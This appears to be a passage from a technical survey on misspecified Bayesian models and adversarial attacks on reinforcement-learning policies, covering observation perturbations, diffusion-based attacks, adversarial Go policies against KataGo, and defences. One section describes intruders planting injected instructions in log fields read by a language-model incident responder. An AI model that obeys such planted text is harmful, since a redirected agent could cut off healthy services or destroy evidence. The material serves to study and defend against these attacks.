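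**Tempered posteriors** reduce the weight of all the evidence, old and new. They raise the probability of the data to a power w, usually between 0 and 1:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ)^w × P(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's unknown quantities, and setting w to 1 gives ordinary Bayes' rule. Tempering works well when a model counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose two detectors read the same traffic and always agree, but the model treats them as independent. One alert from each would raise the belief in a compromise from 0.05 to 0.77, although the correct figure is 0.30. Setting w to 0.5 corrects the error exactly.

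In the regression problem, Grünwald and van Ommen chose w by testing how well different values would have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. Their method, SafeBayes, did far better than standard Bayesian inference when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. In one example with 100 data points, the method gave a w of about 0.4.

Tempering is much less useful against the quiet intruder. With w at 0.5, the belief takes twice as long to fall but still heads towards zero. The defender also handles familiar intruders worse, because a single alert now raises the belief only to 0.13, too little to prompt a restoration. Jewson adds that one value of w generally can't correct the stated uncertainty for every unknown quantity at once. Tempering didn't solve the neural-network problem either. Izmailov and colleagues tried "cold" posteriors, which give the evidence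 more weight rather than less, and found little improvement on average.

**A wider set of hypotheses** deals with the quiet intruder more directly. Suppose the designers split the 0.05 chance of compromise into 0.04 for ordinary intruders and 0.01 for quiet ones, who raise no more alerts than a clean server does. A lack of alerts then rules out ordinary intruders but leaves the probability of a quiet one at about 0.01. If the risk of a quiet compromise recurs every hour, the total probability passes 0.25 after a little over a day without a restoration. The defender then restores the server without any alert, much as it would on a fixed schedule.

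This is the best remedy for a danger that engineers can at least roughly describe. It requires more computation and a prior probability for something they may never have seen. It also doesn't always help. In the regression experiment, adding candidates made matters worse as long as all of them were wrong about the noise. Jewson notes that even very complex models can be misspecified, and that complexity can make a model harder to interpret.

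**Model checks** look for signs that every hypothesis is wrong. The cheapest check is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under slightly different assumptions. For the intruder who may have entered before midnight, the belief depends heavily on the assumed detection rate:

| Assumed detection rate | Belief after one alert | Belief after two silent hours | Belief after ten hours with one alert |
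|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.0000006 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the last column, the answer varies by a factor of nearly 100,000 depending on a number that an attacker can change, which should worry any operator. According to Jewson, formal analyses of this kind are rare for the part of a model that describes how the data arise.

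A sensitivity analysis shows that the belief is fragile but not which row is true. Comparing predicted and observed alerts wouldn't identify the true row either, because alerts in 10% of hours are what the defender expects from a clean server. That requires a different source of evidence, such as forensic inspections of randomly chosen servers, including those the system considers safe.

Suppose engineers inspect 20 servers that have been silent for a day and find three compromised. If each server had the 0.015 probability of compromise that the model assigns, the chance of finding three or more would be about 0.3%, so the engineers should distrust the model. Inspections take staff time, mostly spent on clean machines, and evidence that the model is wrong doesn't identify the correct one. Inspections are still probably the most valuable of these remedies against an unfamiliar attacker, because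 they can work even if nobody anticipated the attack.

### Is the updating to blame?

A Bayesian can reply that none of this counts against Bayes' rule, because the conclusions follow from the prior and the model, and the errors come from false assumptions in those. With the correct detection rate, the defender's belief would have stayed at 0.05. Grünwald and van Ommen found no problem when the noise matched the model, and Izmailov and colleagues improved their networks by changing the prior rather than the rule.

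There is also a justification for Bayesian updating that doesn't require a true model. Jewson presents the posterior as the belief that minimises the sum of two penalties:

(average of −ln P(data | θ) under the belief) + (divergence of the belief from the prior)

The belief therefore balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior. On this view, it is still a reasonable summary of the evidence for anyone who accepts these penalties. An operator who cares about missed intrusions might not accept them, because they led the defender to prefer model B and ignore single alerts.

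The reply is logically correct, and it matters for repairs because engineers who blame the updating rule may overlook a detection rate they could have measured. But it offers little reassurance about new threats, because nobody can confirm that the model is right for them. Posterior probabilities always add up to 1 across the hypotheses supplied, so they cannot show that all of those hypotheses are wrong.

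Bayesian updating can't always correct its own failures, either. Grünwald and van Ommen first thought of treating the weight on the evidence as another unknown and learning it with Bayes' rule, but in their regression problem this did not reduce the weight nearly enough. Standard Bayesian updating scores how well the blended prediction of all the models matched past data, and here that prediction looked good even though the models behind it were poor. SafeBayes scores the predictions of individual models instead, so it chose a much smaller weight.

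## How can an attacker defeat a policy by changing what it observes?

An attacker who can falsify a policy's observations can make it act badly without corrupting its training. The policy may respond to its observations exactly as its designers intended, but the observations are wrong. Such an observation attack does not change the true state of the world. For example, an attacker might send a drone false position readings, or delete an alert before the defender's software reads it.

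An attacker can also change the environment itself, which is different from changing the policy's observations of it. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) let an attacker put onions and dishes on the empty counters of a simulated kitchen before the policy starts cooking. The policy observes the kitchen accurately but performs badly in it, and they found that existing methods for making policies robust may not suit this kind of attack.

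If an attacker could show a policy anything at all, the policy could do little better than ignore its observations. Researchers therefore give the attacker a perturbation budget, ε, which usually limits the change to each input:

B(s) = every observation ŝ whose inputs all lie within ε of their true values in s

In an image with brightness values from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255 lets the attacker change each pixel's value by one step on the standard 8-bit scale, which is too little for a person to notice.

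### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a driving policy scores braking slightly higher than accelerating. The gradient of that margin gives, for each input, how much the margin would change if the input rose a little. To shrink the margin fastest, the attacker moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction reduces it. If gᵢ is the gradient for input i, the margin falls by about:

ε × ( |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ| )

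An attacker can change each input slightly so that the small effects on the policy's output add up. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked game-playing policies that read four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. If every input mattered equally, a coordinated change to all of them would have 28,224 times the effect of changing one. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and together would typically have only about 168 times the effect of changing one input. A policy that copes well with sensor noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

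Huang and colleagues were the first to use such altered inputs against reinforcement learning policies in operation. They tested four Atari games and three training algorithms, and in many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the policy's return by half or more. Rounding the image to 8 bits removes a change that small, so the attacker would have to alter the pixel values after rounding. The result is therefore stronger evidence that these networks are sensitive to small changes than that an attacker could exploit this by altering the scene in front of a camera.

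An attacker can also change a few pixels by a large amount. In Pong, the best such change drew a fake ball below the real one. Attacks computed on one policy often worked on another trained for the same game, though less well, so keeping a policy's network secret gives only limited protection.

### Attacking a sequence of decisions

A policy's mistakes affect the states that follow, so an attacker can do great harm by changing observations only at the most important moments. Suppose an intruder breaks into the server from the earlier example and hides every alert until a scheduled restoration 24 hours later. With a detection rate of 0.8, the intruder must delete about 19 alerts. The unattended compromise costs 480, more than half the alert-based policy's normal cost over 1,000 hours.

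Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the attacker picks an observation ŝ from B(s), the policy acts on ŝ, and the world responds to that action from the true state s. For a fixed policy π, the return under the strongest attacker satisfies:

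V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) × [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ], summed over actions a and next states s′

The false observation affects only the policy's choice of action. Because V(s′) appears on the right-hand side, the strongest attacker weighs future damage and may pass up a small loss now to cause a larger one later. As *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, a policy under a fixed attack behaves like a different policy with accurate observations. The attacker in effect chooses a new policy for the victim, within the limits of its budget.

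The designers want a policy whose V(s) is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy may not exist. A simplified server example shows why. Suppose a monitor reports whether the server is clean or compromised, and an attacker can swap the two reports. If we judge each hour separately, restoring incurs a penalty of 5 in either state, and waiting incurs a penalty of 20 if the server is compromised.

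| Policy | Worst expected cost if clean | Worst expected cost if compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the monitor | 5 | 20 |
| Never restore | 0 | 20 |
| Always restore | 5 | 5 |
| Restore half the time, at random | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Never restoring is best for a clean server and always restoring is best for a compromised one, but no policy achieves both 0 and 5. Following the monitor would be ideal without an attacker, but under attack it does worse than a coin toss in both states. Zhang and colleagues' proof uses a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an attack gets no reward under attack, while random actions still get some.

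Defence is still possible under the theorem, because designers can settle the conflict by deciding how much weight to give each state. For example, if the server has a 0.05 chance of being compromised, never restoring has the lowest average cost in the table. The theorem also covers only policies that react to the latest observation alone. A policy with memory might detect that a report contradicts earlier ones.

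### Training a policy to resist

Zhang and colleagues found that the obvious defence, adversarial training on attacked observations, often backfires in its simple form. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a policy trained with the standard algorithm PPO earned a reward of about 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the strongest of five attacks. When half the training steps were attacked, the resulting policy earned 174 without an attack and 42 under the strongest. Wang and Liu, who saw a similar problem in their kitchen task, suggest that a badly disabled policy may never earn the rewards it needs to learn from.

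Zhang and colleagues instead added a smoothness penalty, which lowers a policy's training score if a change within the budget would alter its action much. They justify it with a bound on the loss from the strongest attack:

largest loss in return ≤ α × (largest change in action probabilities within the budget)

α = 2 × [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × (largest possible reward, in absolute size)

When γ is 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward, but two returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by no more than about 1%. It explains why smoothness should help, but it guarantees little protection in practice.

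The measured gains were much larger than the bound suggests. On Humanoid, a more complex simulated robot, a policy trained with one version of the penalty had a return of 6,074 under the strongest attack, compared with 884 for ordinary PPO. The penalty also raised the return without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624.

Later defences used stronger opponents. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning and alternates between improving the attacker and the policy. WocaR-RL (2022) trains an extra network to estimate the worst return an attacker could cause.

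*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) suggests that several of these defences are weaker than earlier tests indicated. Andam and colleagues rewrote the main methods and tested each resulting policy against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. They also tested their own method, Advis, which estimates worst-case returns from ordinary training data. The table gives the return without an attack, then against the most damaging attacker.

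| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Alternating training | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

The smoothness penalty preserved 77% of the return on one robot and 7% on another, so a good result on a single task is weak evidence for the method. On two of the three robots, WocaR-RL had the highest return without an attack, but it had the lowest return under attack on all three. Advis performed best in the worst case but lost a good deal of ordinary performance on Hopper and Walker2d. The designers of Advis ran the comparison, and results varied widely between runs, so an independent test would be useful.

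Andam and colleagues compared the most damaging 5% of one type of attacker for each defence and found little overlap. This finding is probably more important than the ranking. An attacker tuned to beat an older defence may therefore fail against a new one only because nobody retuned it. Their full test took about 8,300 hours of processor time per robot, which helps explain why earlier researchers tried fewer attackers.

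### Filtering the observations

A designer can also filter the policy's inputs instead of changing the policy. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) passed each observation of a simulated motorway through three filters and averaged the results. One filter adds random noise, another rebuilds the observation with a network trained on clean data, and the third discards minor patterns.

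An attack cut the driving policy's average reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised its collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. Each filter alone raised the reward only to about 7, but the ensemble raised it to 18.38 and lowered the collision rate to 0.09.

That is a large improvement against this attacker, who computed a single gradient step on the policy without the filters. An adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows about the defence, would compute the change through the filters as well. Averaging three filters doesn't prevent this, so the experiment supports a claim only about attackers who don't know about the filters.

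More sophisticated filters use diffusion models, networks that generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Two such defences, DMBP and DP-DQN, use recent observations to estimate the true state behind an altered image. They had withstood the leading attacks, even those with large budgets.

### Realistic images that change the meaning

Those attacks spread noise over an image but leave every object where it was. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the defences succeed largely because of this weakness. Their attack, SHIFT, uses its own diffusion model to generate believable images that lead the policy to a harmful action.

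Both versions of the attack make a simulated car drive on when there are pedestrians at a crossing ahead. SHIFT-O removes the pedestrians from the policy's observations, while SHIFT-I shows the policy a consistent but imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

The table gives average returns over ten runs under SHIFT-O. All the policies use DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. AirSim is the driving simulator and the others are video games.

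| Task | No attack, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, smoothness penalty | Attacked, DMBP filter | DMBP, a quarter of steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −9.8 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.4 | 22.0 | 31.0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | −375.0 | −184.8 | 65.4 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 20.8 | 22.8 |

Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers returns by more than 50% in various environments. This is accurate for Pong and Doom when SHIFT attacks every step, and nearly accurate for the filtered policy in AirSim. In Freeway, however, three of the five defences, including the smoothness penalty, kept more than half of the undefended policy's normal return against both versions of SHIFT, even when it attacked every step.

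Even so, SHIFT was much more damaging than earlier attacks. In Freeway, DP-DQN's return was 29.0 under a standard gradient attack with a budget of 15/255, 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I.

SHIFT succeeds by dropping the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. That limit allows faint noise everywhere but rules out erasing a pedestrian, which changes a few pixels a lot. On a standard measure of visual similarity, where identical images score 1, SHIFT-O's images in Freeway scored 0.999 and the gradient attack's scored 0.746. Because SHIFT can change individual pixels a lot, a smoothness penalty trained for small changes to each pixel gives no particular protection, and in Doom and AirSim it did slightly worse than no defence.

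The last column shows how much timing can matter. SHIFT-O attacked only the quarter of steps where the policy's estimates for its best and worst actions differed most. In Pong, this lowered the undefended policy's score to −20.8, almost the lowest possible. In Doom, it lowered the return only from 75.4 to 55.0. A few changes are enough in some tasks, but in others the policy has time to recover. Sun and colleagues also tested SHIFT-I at a quarter of the steps, but those results are less relevant to timing because SHIFT-I keeps showing the policy imaginary images between those steps.

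Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the policy and its defences, sees the true state in real time and can replace the images. This is a sensible worst case for a test, but few real attackers would have so much access, and one who did might find it easier to control the brakes directly than to replace the images.

A single true image is also enough to reveal that SHIFT-I's sequence of images is false, and SHIFT-O makes objects vanish abruptly, which a good enough detector might notice. Sun and colleagues know of no attack that changes the meaning of an image while staying both consistent with recent observations and close to the truth. A separate sensor that the attacker can't reach, such as a radar that still detects the pedestrian, is therefore probably a better defence than another filter on the same camera.

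### What a certificate covers

Tests can miss a stronger attack, but a certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a size limit. Zhang and colleagues certify individual actions by calculating how far a network's outputs could move if its inputs changed by up to ε. If the chosen action still has the highest output throughout that range, no attack within the limit can change it. They report the share of actions in test episodes that can be certified this way.

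The share of a policy's actions that are proved safe can differ greatly from its measured performance. One defended Pong policy kept a perfect score of 21 under attack even though none of its actions were proved safe, so it may have been safe despite the lack of proof.

The opposite mistake, trusting a policy because most of its actions pass the test, is more dangerous. Even if 99% of the actions pass, an attacker can target the other 1% and push the policy into states the test didn't cover, where the 99% figure no longer applies.

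Certified smoothing covers a whole episode. The designers add random noise to every observation and measure the probability p that the policy still succeeds. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of success under attack is at least:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. D, the total size of the attack, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every input over the episode. If p is 0.95 and D equals σ, the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.74. If D is twice σ, the guarantee falls to 0.36.

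The attacker has to spread D over all inputs and steps, so with 28,224 inputs and 100 steps, a D equal to σ allows an equal change of only σ/1,680 to each input at each step. Changing 100 pixels by 0.5 in a single image, perhaps enough to hide a distant pedestrian, makes D equal to 5. Even with a σ of 0.5, which would obscure most of the picture, the guarantee would then be practically zero.

An action certificate covers one decision, and a smoothing certificate covers the outcome of an episode. Both apply only to perturbations within their budgets, and neither offers useful protection against an attack like SHIFT.

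### Do Bayesian networks notice an attack?

A Bayesian neural network averages over many sets of weights, so an input change that causes an error with one set might not do so with the others, or might at least raise the network's uncertainty. Several papers reported such robustness, and *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) checked those whose code was public.

In the most striking case, earlier researchers had reported that a Bayesian network correctly classified 97.0% of attacked images of handwritten digits. After Feng and colleagues corrected the test, the network classified 2.19% correctly.

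The original code applied one step of the calculation twice and let large numbers overflow, so the gradient was zero for many images. The attack then had no direction to follow and failed for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. In Feng and colleagues' own tests, a repeated gradient attack cut accuracy from 99.3% to 0.6% for a Bayesian network and from 99.3% to 1.1% for an ordinary one, both below the 10% expected from guessing.

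They then tested whether uncertainty could reveal an attack. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, let each network reject the ones it was least certain about, and averaged its accuracy on the rest over many rejection rates. If a network misclassifies every attacked image and classifies every clean one correctly, it scores 87.5% with perfect detection, 50% with random rejection, and 12.5% if it always rejects clean images first.

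| Bayesian method, handwritten digits | One-step attack | Repeated attack on accuracy | Attack on accuracy and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Variational, over weights | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| Variational, over functions | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |

Uncertainty exposed the crude one-step attack, so a tester who tried only that attack would conclude that the defence worked. Under the repeated attack, the three methods that needed less computation did worse than random rejection because they generally assigned lower uncertainty to attacked images than to clean ones. This happened even when the attack was not designed to reduce uncertainty.

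Feng and colleagues conclude that all four methods fail. This slightly overstates the failure of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which stayed above 50% on digits but fell to 48% and 41% on pictures of clothing. Even so, it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights.

These experiments used image classifiers, but they matter for any policy that refers uncertain cases to a person. Under a repeated attack, such a policy could refer the clean cases and handle the attacked ones itself.

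An explicit belief about a hidden state has the same weakness. If an attacker deletes an alert, the defender becomes more confident that the server is clean, because Bayes' rule includes no check that an observation is genuine.

### Language models that read an intruder's text

Newer network defenders read text as well as numbers. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter language model to read system logs and alerts and plan a recovery. The model estimates how far the recovery has progressed, proposes three actions, simulates what might follow each and chooses the one with the quickest predicted recovery. If the actual alerts differ from its predictions, a larger model, GPT-5.2, reassesses the attacker's tactics.

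Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23% faster than with three leading general-purpose models. They counted most actions as one unit of time and used GPT-5.2 to judge which were unnecessary, so the figure measures plan length rather than minutes saved.

When a policy uses a language model to read logs, an intruder who can write part of a log has a new way to interfere. A web server may record the addresses that visitors request, and a login system may record the user names they type. An intruder can use these entries to plant an injected instruction, which is text that the intruder hopes the model will treat as a command instead of evidence. A conventional reinforcement learner that receives only alert counts does not have this weakness, but it also loses the detail in the logs, which is why Gao and colleagues wanted a language model.

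The defences described above don't transfer easily to text. A sentence has no natural equivalent of moving every pixel by at most ε, because changing one word can reverse its meaning. Checking predictions against new alerts could catch some errors, but GPT-5.2 receives the logs too, so the same planted text could reach both models.

The possible harm is also greater when the model writes its own actions. One example plan from Gao and colleagues blocks network traffic and wipes a server's hard drive. Those steps suit the ransomware infection in the example, but an intruder who could redirect them might cut off a healthy service or destroy evidence.

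Gao and colleagues tested the system on four collections of recorded incidents, dated from 2014 to 2024. The attackers could not have written log entries to mislead a system that did not yet exist, so the results can't show how serious this risk is. A more informative test would add misleading text to the fields an outsider can write to and count how often the recovery plan gets worse.

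## How can an opponent defeat a policy by the way it acts?

An opponent who can't directly alter a policy's inputs can still influence what the policy observes, because the policy observes the opponent's behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that a pedestrian cannot add noise to a car's camera image or make a building disappear, but can change the image by moving. An adversarial policy is an opponent's way of acting, trained to use only legal moves to make a particular policy fail. The targeted policy's observations are then accurate, so a second trustworthy sensor would only confirm them.

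### Training against a frozen victim

Learning to beat an opponent who is also learning is hard, because the right answer keeps changing. The attacker avoids this by training against a frozen copy of the victim, a policy that no longer changes. The victim then becomes part of the environment. If the attacker takes action u in state s, and the victim chooses action a with probability π(a | s), the attacker faces these dynamics:

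T′(s, u, s′) = Σ π(a | s) × T(s, u, a, s′), summed over the victim's actions a

The attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so it can use reinforcement learning to solve it, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. The attacker needs to see how the victim acts but doesn't need to know how the victim's network works.

Gleave and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume the attacked policy is fixed, since engineers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then stop changing it. This makes the policy easier to test, but it also lets an attacker develop an attack against a policy that won't change.

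### Winning by falling over

The best-known experiment by Gleave and colleagues uses two simulated humanoid robots, a runner that tries to cross a finish line and a blocker that tries to stop it. Earlier researchers had trained the robots for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which policies improve by playing against current or past versions of one another. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps.

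The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical one.

| Blocker | Blocker's win rate when the runner sees it | Blocker's win rate when the runner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
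| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Seeing the opponent helps the runner against a normal blocker but badly hurts it against the adversarial one. Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of the time, so the strange posture alone doesn't explain the harm. Testing the runner only against unusual opponents like these would therefore have made it look reliable.

The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over 88% of the time while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse still when both robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that attacks get easier as the opponent controls more of what the victim observes, though a four-legged robot is also harder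 to topple.

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary lay flat and tripped the runner, so the defence had at least forced the adversary to make contact.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

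These robots moved less skilfully than people, so poor training might have explained their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores possible continuations, and the amount of search before each move is measured in visits.

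The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect its weights. When their adversary searched for a move, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against versions that searched more.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training had. A simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely, so the researchers added that rule and trained again. The second adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This cyclic attack also worked with the passing rule switched off:

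| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defense because at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

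The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game. It then collapsed, often one move before the capture, so an operator relying on it would have had almost no warning.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These low rates understate how much the programs share the weakness, because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies. One member of the research team, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the same strategy to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo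 and two more programs.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained the cyclic attack. According to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for longer, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits of search per move.

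In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks trained in this way and added two defences of their own. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to find an attack and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This change should have helped if the problem came from processing the board in small neighbourhoods.

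The table includes one result, the 27%, from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
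| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. Most of the other attacks are variations on the ring. A person who learns to defend against one can defend against the rest with little extra effort, but training KataGo against one variation didn't prepare it for the next.

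The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But the adversary from the last round still won 42% of games against the same defender with 16 times as much search.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing and that finding the next attack is the bottleneck. Over the nine rounds, searching for attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Even so, training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computing that went into the defender, which puts anyone who has to protect such a system for years at a disadvantage.

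### Exploitability and the limits of self-play

Exploitability measures how far a policy's worst result falls below the best result that any policy could guarantee:

e(π) = v* − min over μ of U(π, μ)

U(π, μ) is the policy's expected score against an opponent who acts according to μ, and v* is the highest score a policy can guarantee against every opponent.

Suppose a defender can inspect only one of two servers, A and B, each night, and an intruder attacks one of them. The defender scores 1 for inspecting the right server and 0 otherwise. Choosing by coin toss guarantees an average of 0.5, and no policy guarantees more. In past records, intruders attacked A on 80% of nights.

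| Policy | Score against past intruders | Score against the worst intruder | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspect A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Inspect A on 70% of nights | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The policy with the best record can be the easiest to beat if its actions are predictable. If a defender always inspects A, an intruder who works this out will attack B.

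Self-play can fail to solve this, even though each side keeps looking for the other's weaknesses. Suppose each side learns the best reply to the other's latest policy. The defender inspects A, the intruder moves to B, the defender follows, and the intruder returns to A. Every new policy beats the one it trained against, but every one has an exploitability of 0.5. In fictitious play, a procedure dating from 1951, each side instead replies to the average of all the other's past policies, and those averages approach a coin toss between A and B.

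Another difficulty in a game as large as Go is that a program learns only from positions that its own games reach. If large rings decide one practice game in 100,000, a program that mishandles them every time loses only 0.001% of its practice games that way, so training does little to correct the mistake. An attacker can then steer nearly every game towards a ring. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness now that the vision transformer has failed too, but they haven't ruled out a more general problem with deep learning.

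Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, but a successful adversary gives a lower bound. If the players take each colour equally often, the game is symmetric and v* is a 50% win rate, so an adversary that wins 97.3% of games shows an exploitability of at least 0.47. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general test by training an approximate best reply. The method learned to exploit a version of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo builds on. A failed search proves much less, since a better attacker might still succeed.

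Some methods train against a wider range of opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains drones against the latest version of their target in half the episodes and against a growing pool of older versions in the rest. This guards against forgetting, but the pool still contains only opponents produced by the training. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) trains directly against worst-case opponents and proves that exploitability approaches zero under its assumptions. This requires calculating the worst-case opponent, which is impossible in Go.

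The evidence that specialised methods do better in practice is also weaker than researchers had assumed. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods based on fictitious play and two other game-theoretic ideas did not outperform generic reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO.

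A low measured exploitability can also mislead. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes an agent for competitive Pokémon battles that calculates a mixture of actions at each decision. An informed opponent's best reply gained only 0.0004 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. However, this calculation uses payoffs estimated by the agent's own search. KataGo's own estimates were wrong about the ring, so a test based on them would have missed it.

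### Opponents that would also hurt themselves

These examples assume that one side's loss is the other's gain. On a road, any driver can ruin another's journey by causing a crash, so an adversary trained only to lower the victim's reward may learn only sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that in a coin-collecting game, such an adversary reduced every victim's reward to zero by not collecting coins.

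The paper's method rules out self-sabotage, and it revealed a more useful failure in a victim that relied on the other player moving around it clockwise. For a driving policy, this matters more than proof that another car can hit it, because an innocent driver with different habits could trigger the same failure.

### Opponents that behave well until trusted

A policy that keeps learning does not stay fixed, but an opponent can influence what it learns. *StratFormer* (2026), which models opponents in games with hidden information, notes that the best reply to a modelled opponent can become highly exploitable if the model is wrong. In the inspection example, an intruder could leave harmless traces on server A for weeks, until the defender always inspected A, and then attack B.

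Harmless behaviour can be just as misleading as the false alarms that poisoned the defender's belief earlier. Suppose an outside supplier's maintenance program runs on the network under supervision. Letting it run unsupervised would save 1 a day, but a hostile act would cost 100. If p is the probability of a hostile act on a given day, dropping supervision is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) − 100p > 0, so p must be below 1/101

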